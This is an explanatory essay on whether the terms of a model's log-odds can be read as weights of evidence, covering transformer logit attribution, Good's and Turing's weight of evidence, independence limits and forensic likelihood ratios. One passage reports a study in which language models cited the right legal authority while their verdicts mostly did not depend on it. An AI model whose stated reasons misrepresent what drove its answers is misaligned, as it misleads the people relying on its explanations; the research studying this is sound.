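# Splitting a model's log-odds into evidence contributions

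## Log-odds, logits and the argument to be tested

When a classifier or a language model chooses between two answers, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other) measure how far it leans towards one of them. In many models the log-odds are a sum, with one term for each feature of the input (a word in an email, a patient's age) or for each internal part of the model. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how models arrive at their outputs, often list the terms by size and read the list as an explanation of what pushed the model towards or away from an answer, and by how much. This resembles an older practice in statistics, where independent pieces of evidence are added up on the log-odds scale. Judging whether a model's terms are evidence in that older sense requires the arithmetic of odds, a rough picture of the transformer (the design behind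 most language models) and a clear statement of what the terms would have to be to qualify.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds are the probability of one alternative divided by the probability of the other. If a spam filter gives an email a probability of 0.12 of being spam, the odds of spam are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −2. Equal probabilities give odds of 1 and a log-odds of 0. Swapping the alternatives only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the same email has a log-odds of about +2 of being legitimate. A log-odds of ℓ corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)).

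Now suppose the filter finds a suspicious link in the email, and the link adds 2 to the log-odds. The log-odds rise from −2 to 0, and the probability of spam rises from 0.12 to 0.50. In another email, the same link raises the log-odds from 4 to 6, but the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 |
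| 4 | 54.6 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.998 |

Both times, the link added 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, wherever they start. Close to certainty, the probability has almost no room left to rise, but the chance that the email is legitimate still falls from 1.8% to 0.25%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about language models. A part of the model that adds 2 to an answer's score can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline, so measuring the part by its effect on probability can make it seem trivial in one prompt and decisive in another.

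### From logits to log-odds

A language model does not compute log-odds directly. Given some text, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = e^(logit of t) / (sum of e^(logit of s) over all tokens s)

A common test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the natural next word is "Mary". Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 14.0 and "John" a logit of 12.6. When we divide the probability of "Mary" by the probability of "John", the softmax denominator cancels because both probabilities share it. This leaves e^(14.0 − 12.6), or odds of about 4 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 1.4. The logit difference is therefore exactly the log-odds between the two tokens.

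*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) points out a practical use for the cancellation. Many companies that sell access to a closed model reveal at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens. An outsider cannot recover the logits from these, but can get the exact log-odds between two of those tokens by subtracting one log-probability from the other.

The odds depend on which alternatives are compared. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.25, the odds of "Mary" against "John" are 4, but the odds of "Mary" against everything else are only 1.5. A logit difference measures the log-odds between the two named tokens and doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every logit would change neither the logit differences nor the probabilities.

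### A transformer in outline

A transformer begins by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of the text. The vector is a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in some large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this picture its usual form. It compares the stream to a communication channel, because the stream does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another through it.

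An attention head gives each position in the text so far a weight and moves information from the heavily weighted positions into the current one. At the end of the sentence about the milk, a head might fetch "Mary" from near the beginning. Each layer has several heads. The original description of the transformer joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products gives exactly the same answer, which is why we can speak of a single head's output.

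An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, follows the heads and works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron in this layer as detecting some pattern in the stream and adding its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

Normalization layers come before these components, and one more comes at the end. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, used in the Llama and Qwen models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then rescale each entry by a learned factor.

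The last step is the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the normalized stream with the column for "Mary": multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Subtract the column for "John" from the column for "Mary", and the dot product with that difference yields the log-odds in one go. The whole model then comes down to two lines:

final stream = embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

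log-odds of "Mary" over "John" = normalized final stream · (column for "Mary" − column for "John")

### Two questions in one phrase

"What evidence drove the decision" mixes two questions. The first is which observations bear on the truth, such as whether suspicious links are more common in spam than in honest mail. The second is which parts of the input or the model changed the output, such as whether this filter would have produced a different number without the link. Facts about email answer the first question, but the second depends on the filter. A badly trained filter may add 2 to the log-odds of spam for an exclamation mark, even if exclamation marks are no more common in spam than in other mail.

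Philosophers make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt chancellor may do so because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

Keith Lehrer gave a stranger case, about belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* retells. Everyone believes that a lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer is superstitious and concludes from the cards that the client is innocent of the eighth. He later finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognizes as proof of this. But the crimes are so grisly, and the wish to have found the one murderer so strong, that the reasoning alone could not convince him, and he believes in the client's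 innocence only because of the cards. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing, on the grounds that a man who believes something solely because of the cards does not know it. They disagree about what knowledge requires, but neither disputes that the reasoning supports the belief or that the lawyer holds it because of the cards.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) report a similar result. They trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then used Shapley values to divide the predictions among those four features and body mass index, which the model had never seen. Shapley values average a feature's marginal effect over every order in which the features could be added.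 Body mass index received no credit under the version of the method that breaks the correlations between features, but it received some under the version that preserves them.

Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the second true to the data, and they argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. Their experiments support this. In a model of loan defaults, resetting the features that the model-true version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted log-odds of default much faster than resetting those that the data-true version ranked highest. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the data-true version found more of the 40. The distinction still applies to recent work such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which presents a method that estimates feature importance from data and predictions alone. Without access to the model,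 such a method can only aim to be true to the data.

With language models, the word "attribution" covers both questions. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that support an output from training documents that influenced the model to produce it. An astronomy page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres supports a chatbot's matching answer even if the model never trained on the page. Conversely, methods that trace influence sometimes flag training documents unrelated to the subject.

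A model's account of its reasons does not establish which of them determined its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open-weight models by having them decide legal cases and name the authority they relied on. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. The researchers then kept the facts of human-rights cases fixed and asked about the article on torture instead of the article on private life. The verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are rough because there were only about thirty cases per model, and an unchanged verdict is not necessarily a mistake, since the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Still, naming the right authority was a poor guide to whether the verdict depended on it.

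### The argument in four premises

Someone who reads a list of log-odds terms as the evidence behind a decision relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. The decision is a log-odds between two stated alternatives.
2. That log-odds is exactly a sum of terms.
3. Each term is the weight of a definite piece of evidence.
4. Taking that piece of evidence, or that component, away would change the log-odds by about its term.

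Therefore the terms are the evidence that drove the decision, each with the size of its push.

Premise 1 defines what needs explaining, which for the sentence about the milk is why the model favors "Mary" over "John". A component that raises both names' logits equally is left out of the explanation, even if it did a lot to make the next word a name. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage of the logit difference, because it lets a researcher control for whatever the two answers share. They also warn that the difference can grow because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong one's falls, and they recommend looking at the separate logits as well.

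"Exactly" in premise 2 means that nothing is left over. For example, the spam filter's log-odds might be a constant of −2, plus 2 for the link, minus 0.5 for a familiar sender, which totals −0.5. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three things to which researchers attribute a model's output: input features, training data and model components. The filter's sum is over features, while the natural sum in a transformer is over components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this sum in full. The margin between two answers equals the embedding's contribution plus one contribution from each head and each MLP layer, all divided by the root mean square of the final stream. Crediting each component with its share of this sum is called direct logit attribution.

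Numbers can add up exactly to a model's log-odds without being evidence. The 1.4 between "Mary" and "John" is also 10 minus 8.6, and nobody would call those two numbers evidence. Premise 3 is the claim that a model's terms are weights of evidence. In statistics, the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) builds explanations of classifiers on this quantity and gives the example of a doctor for whom a fever doubles the odds of flu. The fever's weight is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so seeing it adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whether flu was rare or common to begin with. Premise 3 therefore requires each term to be the weight of a definite observation. That observation is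 easy to identify in the spam filter, where the feature has a name, but someone has to work out what it is for the output of an attention head.

Premise 4 is about an intervention. If we delete the link and run the filter again, the log-odds should fall by about 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats dividing up one prediction and asking how it would change if someone altered a feature as different operations. In transformers, the two might agree because components add to the stream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. "John" appears twice in the sentence about the milk, so the component adds 1 to the log-odds of "Mary" whatever the other components contribute. In their experience, when they overwrite parts of a model's computation with values from another run, most effects add in this way on the logit scale. Exceptions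 include a component whose output depends on the logit difference already in the stream.

The word "evidence" in the conclusion depends on premise 3, and the word "drove" depends on premise 4. Without premise 3, the terms would still show which parts of the input or the model moved the output, but some of those parts might have no bearing on the truth, like the exclamation mark. Without premise 4, the terms would measure how strongly various observations favour each answer, but any of those observations might support the model's output without having caused it, as the complicated line of reasoning supported the lawyer's belief without causing it.

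## Weight of evidence and when weights add

Weights of evidence don't always add as fixed numbers, one per observation. They may not add this way when observations share a source, and they almost never do when an answer competes with many rivals at once. This raises a doubt about Premise 3, that each term of a model's log-odds is the weight of a definite piece of evidence, even though the spam filter's sum and the transformer's both look like tallies of evidence.

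### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Let H and H′ be two rival hypotheses and E an observation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after the observation:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if H is true. The same formula holds for H′. When we divide one by the other, P(E) cancels, as the softmax denominator did, and taking logarithms turns the product that remains into a sum:

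log [P(H | E) / P(H′ | E)] = log [P(H) / P(H′)] + log [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)]

The left side is the log-odds after the observation. The first term on the right is the log-odds before it, or the prior log-odds. The last term is the weight of evidence that E provides for H against H′, and the prior does not appear in it.

I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a 6 one third of the time. A 6 is twice as probable with the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so each 6 adds log 2, or 0.693, to the log-odds that the die is loaded. Any other number has a likelihood ratio of (2/3) / (5/6) = 0.8 and adds log 0.8, or −0.223. Four sixes in ten rolls therefore add 4 × 0.693 − 6 × 0.223, or about 1.43, to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.2. If the probability that the die is loaded was 10% before the rolls, it is about 32% after them.

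### Peirce, Turing and Good

The idea of adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale is older than the name. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), Peirce describes a procedure called balancing reasons, which adds up the belief that each argument for a conclusion would produce alone, then subtracts the same sum for the arguments against it. He reasons that for independent arguments to add in this way, the strength of a belief has to follow the logarithm of the odds, which he calls the chance. Peirce was setting out the best case for a view he rejected, that probabilities are degrees of belief. He held that they are frequencies in the world. I. J. Good first thought that Peirce had the definition wrong, but later granted that Peirce had used a special case of it.

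Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the odds form of Bayes' rule in 1921. Twenty years later, Alan Turing derived it independently at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good, who worked with him there, told Turing that his "factor in favour" of a hypothesis was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing tentatively agreed.

The codebreakers kept their running totals on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing named the unit of evidence the ban. One ban multiplies the odds by ten. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4 and equals 0.23 on the natural-logarithm scale. Good considers a deciban about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. A 6 from the suspect die adds 3 decibans, and any other number subtracts 1.

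Turing also found that the factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1, which helps in checking such calculations. If the die is fair, a roll multiplies the odds of loading by 2 one time in six and by 0.8 five times in six, and 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1. The average weight, however, favours the true hypothesis. For the fair die it is about −0.3 decibans a roll, so it will typically take dozens of rolls to clear the die of suspicion.

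### Why the logarithm of the likelihood ratio

Many other formulas could measure how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. Good gets to his by asking for three properties:

1. The weight depends only on the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false.
2. The weight and the prior probability together fix the final probability.
3. The weights of successive observations add, with each later weight taken in the light of the earlier observations.

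The second property requires that two observations of equal weight move the same prior to the same final probability. Bayes' rule allows this only if their likelihood ratios are equal. So if the weight varies continuously with the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, it must be an increasing or decreasing function of that ratio. Likelihood ratios multiply as observations come in, and the only well-behaved functions that turn products into sums are logarithms. The base of the logarithm is a free choice that sets the unit.

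*An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, a paper by David Heckerman that went online in 2013, derives the likelihood ratio in another way. Heckerman requires that an observation's effect not depend on earlier evidence when the two are conditionally independent, meaning that if we knew the true hypothesis, learning one would not change the probability of the other. He shows that any probabilistic measure with this property is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

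Rival measures lack one property or another. The simplest is the rise in probability, P(H | E) − P(H). Successive rises add, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and another from 0.6 to 0.75 make up the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But the rise depends on the prior. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, but raises a probability of 0.9 only to 0.964. Good objected that a gain of 0.25 means very different things at 0.5, where it triples the odds, and at 0.75, where it brings certainty. Starting from 0.9, such a gain is impossible. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed the ratio P(H | E) / P(H). Its logarithm also adds, but it has the same weakness, since going from 0.01 to 0.02 and going from 0.5 to certainty both count as a doubling.

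In 1952, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure of factual support equal to the difference between the two likelihoods divided by their sum. It depends only on the likelihood ratio and runs from −1 to 1, but it doesn't add. A single 6 from the suspect die scores 1/3, and two of them score 3/5, not 2/3.

| Measure of support | Adds over successive observations | Free of the prior |
|---|---|---|
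| Log of the likelihood ratio | Yes | Yes |
| P(H \| E) − P(H) | Yes | No |
| Log of P(H \| E) / P(H) | Yes | No |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's factual support | No | Yes |

All of these formulas are arithmetically correct. The first rival is the right one for finding how many percentage points an observation moved the probability on a given day. But premise 3 requires terms that add up to a log-odds and that each measure an observation's contribution regardless of the prior. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets both requirements.

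In the published discussion of Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out a drawback of a measure that doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose two coin tosses are linked so that they give one head and one tail with probability 0.9, two heads with probability 0.05 and two tails with probability 0.05. Once the first toss comes up heads, "both are heads" and "the second is heads" are equivalent, yet the observation has a weight of +0.75 for the first claim and −2.20 for the second. Seidenfeld took this as a sign that people cannot decide what to believe from weights of evidence. Good answered that the two claims began with different odds, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, and both ended at 1 to 9. A weight measures how far an observation moved the odds, so it needs to be given with the starting odds. Likewise, a list of a model's largest terms needs to include the constant.

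Seidenfeld also recalled that the economist John Maynard Keynes had used "weight" for the total amount of evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. Good compared this to weighing the paper on which the evidence is printed. Still, a log-odds near 0 might come from no evidence or from strong evidence on both sides, and the net sum doesn't distinguish the two cases. To get Keynes's quantity, Good suggested adding the weights without their signs.

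### The chain rule

With two observations, the probability of seeing both under H is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

and likewise under H′. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the chain rule:

weight of E₁ and E₂ together = weight of E₁ + weight of E₂ given E₁

The last term is the logarithm of P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | H′ and E₁). A third observation adds its weight given the first two, and so on. A weight of evidence can always be written as a sum in this way, however strongly the observations depend on each other.

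However, the split depends on the order of the evidence. If E₂ comes first, the total stays the same but the two shares usually change. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this problem in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, where they use the chain rule to explain classifiers. A sequence such as a sentence has a natural order. For images, which have none, the researchers train the model that estimates the probabilities on random orders to reduce the effect.

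An observation has the same weight whatever came before it if the observations are conditionally independent under both hypotheses. The rolls of the die meet this condition because, once we know which die it is, earlier rolls don't change the probabilities for the next one. The weights of a particular pair of observations could also add by coincidence, if the first changed the probability of the second by the same factor under H and under H′. But this can't happen for both E₂ and its absence (unless E₂ is irrelevant anyway), because the likelihood ratios for E₂ occurring and not occurring together determine its probabilities under H and H′. If the first observation leaves both ratios unchanged, it leaves those probabilities unchanged too. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (written in the 1980s and online since 2013), state the general result that evidence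 has fixed weights if and only if it is conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its negation.

Heckerman and Horvitz were writing about expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program made of if-then rules, each with a number for how much it should change belief in a diagnosis. Programmers valued these systems because they could add or delete a rule without editing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz agree that the program would still run after such a change, but they object that the numbers on the remaining rules might no longer be right.

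Their example is an urn that holds either two black balls and one white, or one black and two white. Someone draws balls without replacement. A black ball on the first draw has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the urn being mostly black. If the second ball is also black, the urn must be mostly black, because a mostly white urn holds only one black ball. If the first ball is white, a black second ball has a likelihood ratio of 2. So a black ball on the second draw has a weight of either ln 2 ≈ 0.693 or infinity, depending on the first draw.

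### Three reports from one source

When several observations come from the same source, the later ones usually weigh less. Suppose a witness answers a yes-or-no question and is right with probability 0.749. Three reporters each pass on the answer, and each of them independently gets it wrong with probability 0.199. A single report is then right either because the witness was right and the reporter accurate, or because two errors cancelled:

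0.749 × 0.801 + 0.251 × 0.199 = 0.65

All three reporters say "yes". The first report has a weight of log (0.65 / 0.35) = 0.619. It also makes it more likely that the witness said "yes", which raises the probability that the second reporter says "yes" from 0.65 to 0.755 if the true answer is yes, and from 0.35 to 0.545 if it is no. The second report's likelihood ratio therefore falls from 1.86 to 1.39.

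| "Yes" from | Probability if the answer is yes | Probability if the answer is no | Weight | In units of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.619 | 1 |
| Second reporter | 0.755 | 0.545 | 0.326 | 0.527 |
| Third reporter | 0.789 | 0.707 | 0.109 | 0.176 |

The set-up comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which used it to test how language models combine reports. Together the three reports have about 1.7 times the weight of one. Someone who treated them as independent would give them 3 times the weight of one and, starting from even odds, would be 86% sure of "yes" when 74% is correct. More reporters would add little, because even a thousand could establish only what the witness said, and the witness's statement has a weight of log (0.749 / 0.251) = 1.09, or 1.77 times that of one report.

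The third report gets 0.176 only because it came last. The reporters are equally reliable and say the same thing, so if we shuffle the reports, the same numbers go to different reporters. Shapley values, which average over all the orders, would give each reporter a third of the total.

A report's weight depends on what the reports say as well as on their order. If the third reporter says "no" after two have said "yes", the three reports together weigh exactly as much as one "yes", so the third has a weight of −0.527 and cancels what the second added. If only the second reporter says "no", the weights are +1, −1 and +1, so the third report has the full weight of a first one.

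This matters for models that add fixed amounts. *Logical Activation Functions* (Lowe, Earle and colleagues, 2021) describes a linear layer of a neural network as combining evidence the way Bayes' rule does, by summing log likelihood ratios and giving each source more or less credence. Suppose such a layer receives the three reports, adding a fixed amount w for each "yes" and subtracting w for each "no". Three "yes" reports then total 3w, and two "yes" reports and one "no" total w. The correct totals are about 1.7 and 1, and no value of w produces both, so a sum of fixed terms, one for each report, can't be the weight of this evidence. A network with further layers could learn to recognize agreement and correct for it, but the credit it gave a report would then depend on the other reports.

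### One hypothesis against many

So far we have compared two hypotheses. Now suppose there are three, A, B and C, which are equally probable at the start. An observation has probability 0.8 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.1 under C. We see it twice, and the two occurrences are independent under each hypothesis.

For A against B, the weight is log (0.8 / 0.4) = 0.693 both times. The weight for A against the rest depends on the probability of the observation if A is false. At first B and C are equally probable, so this is the average of 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.25, and the weight is log (0.8 / 0.25) = 1.163. The first occurrence makes B four times as probable as C, so the probability of the observation if A is false rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the weight of the second occurrence is only log (0.8 / 0.34) = 0.856. As C becomes less probable relative to B, the weight of each further occurrence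 approaches 0.693, the weight for A against B.

Even the sign of the weight can change when the same observation occurs twice. If A and B each have a prior probability of 0.1 and C has 0.8, the first occurrence raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.20, because it makes C, the main rival, less probable. The second lowers it to 0.18, because A is now as probable as C and predicts the observation better than B does.

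Heckerman and Horvitz trace the problem to the negation of the hypothesis. "Not A" is a mixture of hypotheses, and evidence changes the proportions of the mixture. In their extreme example, an urn is equally likely to be half black and half white, all white, or all black. Someone draws balls from it, putting each one back. A black ball on the first draw has no weight for the half-and-half urn against the other two, since it is equally probable either way, but a black ball after a white one proves that the urn is half and half.

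Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson proposed a rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying likelihood ratios, and PROSPECTOR, an early expert system for mineral exploration, used it. The rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. In 1981 Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan concluded that if these assumptions hold for each of three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, no evidence can change any of their probabilities.

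*Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (Glymour, 1985) showed that this claim was too strong by giving a counterexample with three equally probable hypotheses and two observations. One observation is as uninformative as a coin toss, and the other occurs exactly when the first hypothesis is true. Both independence assumptions hold, but the second observation still reveals whether the first hypothesis is true. Glymour found that the 1981 proof relied on an earlier theorem whose derivation contained an algebraic error. He left open whether the original claim might hold if no observation could completely rule out a hypothesis.

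Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it does not survive even then, and proved what does. With three or more hypotheses, at most one of the observations can change the probability of any given hypothesis. The proof is short. Let e₁ and e₂ be the overall probabilities of two observations and e₁₂ the probability of both. For a hypothesis with prior h, let x and y be the probabilities of the two observations if it is true. Independence under the negation then requires

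(e₁₂ − xyh)(1 − h) = (e₁ − xh)(e₂ − yh)

Multiply this out and add up the equations for all n hypotheses. Most of the terms collapse, and what is left is

(n − 2) e₁₂ = (n − 2) e₁e₂

With two hypotheses this reads 0 = 0 and forbids nothing. With three or more, it forces the observations to be independent overall, so that e₁₂ = e₁e₂. Putting that back into the first equation gives

(e₁ − x)(e₂ − y) = 0

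One of the brackets must be zero, so one of the observations is as probable under the hypothesis as it is overall and has no bearing on it. Different observations can bear on different hypotheses. In one of Johnson's examples, with four hypotheses, one observation bears only on the first two and the other only on the last two.

Johnson advised assuming independence under each hypothesis but not under its negation. The first assumption is often reasonable. For example, two thermometers with separate errors give independent readings once we know the temperature. But if we know only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a high reading on one thermometer makes a high reading on the other more likely.

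A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so the alternative to any one token is a mixture of all the others. Suppose each piece of evidence had a separate fixed weight for each token against the rest of the vocabulary, and these weights added. By Johnson's theorem, at most one piece of evidence could then affect each token's probability. This restriction does not apply to weights for one token against another, such as "Mary" against "John".

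The same thing happens with logits. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.60 for "Mary", 0.15 for "John" and 0.25 for everything else. Lowering the logit of "John" by 1 raises the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" by 1, but raises the log-odds of "Mary" over all other words, including "John", by only 0.27. Lowering it by 1 again raises the log-odds over all other words by only 0.12, because "John" now has a smaller share of the probability that isn't on "Mary". This is why premise 1 requires two stated alternatives. If one list of fixed contributions is used to explain why a model chose "Mary" over all other words, the contributions will not in general add up to the log-odds.

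Weights of evidence can still add when there are many hypotheses. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) treats all the log-ratios as a vector. ("Calibrated" concerns whether stated likelihood ratios agree with real frequencies.) In the example with A, B and C, each of the two occurrences of the observation adds log 8 for A against C and log 4 for B against C, and those two numbers determine all the other log-ratios. The vector is exact, but for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would have 49,999 entries, too many to explain much.

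Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling out alternatives in stages instead. An explanation of a diagnosis might first cover why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is this particular virus. Each stage is easy to follow because it compares two groups. But a group of diseases is again a mixture, and their method uses the chain rule within each stage, so the order of the symptoms still affects how much credit each one gets.

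### Evidence and causal tendency

Suppose the observations are independent, there are only two hypotheses and every term is a true weight of evidence. It still wouldn't follow that the evidence caused anything. Good saw this early and gave causation a measure of its own in "A Causal Calculus", published in two parts in 1961 and 1962. He defined the tendency of an event F to cause a later event E as the weight of evidence against F that we would get if E failed to happen, given the state of the world just before F:

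tendency of F to cause E = log [P(no E | no F, state of the world) / P(no E | F, state of the world)]

In one of his examples, F is a captain's order to a firing squad and E is the prisoner's death. Suppose the prisoner survives with probability 0.999 if the captain stays silent and 0.1 if he gives the order. The order's tendency to cause the death is log (0.999 / 0.1) = 2.3. The weight of the death as evidence that the captain gave the order is log (0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8. Both numbers come from the same probabilities and are on the same scale, but the first measures causal tendency and the second measures evidence.

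The clause about the state of the world distinguishes evidence for an event from a tendency to cause it. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm. If it falls before 90% of storms and on 10% of other days, the weight of evidence from a fall is log 9, or about 2.2. But if we hold the air pressure fixed, the storm is equally likely whether the needle falls or sticks, so the fall has no tendency to cause the storm.

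In *Probabilistic Causality* (1980), Salmon judged Good's formula seriously flawed as an account of causation, along with the rival theories of Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes. In one of his objections, a player throws a four-sided die, then draws a card and wins if it is red. If the die lands on 4, the player must use a deck in which a quarter of the cards are red. Otherwise the deck is three-quarters red. Landing on 4 is evidence against winning, with a weight of −1.6, and on Good's formula its tendency to cause a win is also negative, −1.1. Yet when a player lands on 4 and draws a red card, the throw is part of the chain of causes that led to the win, even though it made winning less likely. Salmon noted that Good had a way of handling such cases, by looking at the chain in finer detail, but he did not think it rescued the theory.

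The two quantities are distinct however that dispute is resolved. The barometer's fall has a weight of 2.2 whether or not a forecaster ever looks at it, so premise 4 needs its own test even where premise 3 holds.

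## What forensic science requires of a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists present weights of evidence in court, where a wrong number can help send someone to prison. Over several decades they have developed rules for when a number counts as a likelihood ratio, and these rules can be used as a practical test of premise 3. Researchers have also built a forensic voice-comparison system whose output, like the sums in premise 2, exactly equals the sum of its terms. Tests on recordings of known speakers show how badly such a sum can misstate the evidence.

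### The working rules

In a forensic likelihood ratio, the two hypotheses are stated propositions, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. The prosecution might claim that glass fragments on a suspect's coat came from a window broken in a burglary, and the defence that they came from some other window. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' guideline (ENFSI, 2015) covers all kinds of evidence. As quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, it says that an examiner should write an evaluative report only when weighing findings against competing propositions, and that the evaluation is based on a likelihood ratio. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the aim is full adoption in nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute itself had worked this way since 2010.

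Ten years later, ISO published a worldwide standard, *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025). It applies to every forensic discipline, whether the examiner relies on judgement or a statistical model, and it too requires alternative propositions.

The examiner also needs a relevant population. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) reworks an old example in which ten measurements of a broken window's refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) average 1.51846 and five measurements of fragments from a suspect average 1.51847. The value of this agreement depends on how common such glass is. In a survey of 2,269 pieces of window glass, 15 had an index of 1.5185, to four decimals, and 173 had the most common value, 1.5175. If we compare only four decimals and assume that fragments from the window would certainly match it, the likelihood ratio is 2,269 / 15,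 or about 151. For a match at 1.5175, it would be about 13. Both figures assume that the survey resembles the windows the fragments could have come from if the defence is right. It may not if the suspect demolishes old greenhouses for a living, because the fragments could then have come from greenhouse glass.

The expert reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court. Those odds depend on the alibi, the motive and other matters outside a glass examiner's knowledge. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge et al., 2026) applies the same rule to disputed texts. An expert who told the court that the suspect wrote a text would be exceeding the expert's role.

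Finally, someone has to test the method on cases where the truth is known. ISO requires methods to suit their intended use and recommends that validation studies support them. Test conditions matter too, since a system that does well on studio recordings may fail on tapped phone calls. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that calls to validate voice comparison under the conditions of real casework go back to the 1960s.

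Examiners often report the strength of evidence in words, which can fail to match the calculated likelihood ratio. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face images for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but on ENFSI's scale that phrase stands for ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

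The ISO standard also allows categorical opinions, which give no ratio. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, object that such an opinion rests on the examiner's judgement that the findings would be impossible under any alternative. On the log scale, that judgement is an infinite weight, which no finite amount of opposing evidence could offset.

### The expert's choices

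Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, argue that an expert cannot simply give a court a likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, jurors multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. The theory covers one person's decisions, and nothing in it justifies replacing a juror's ratio with the expert's.

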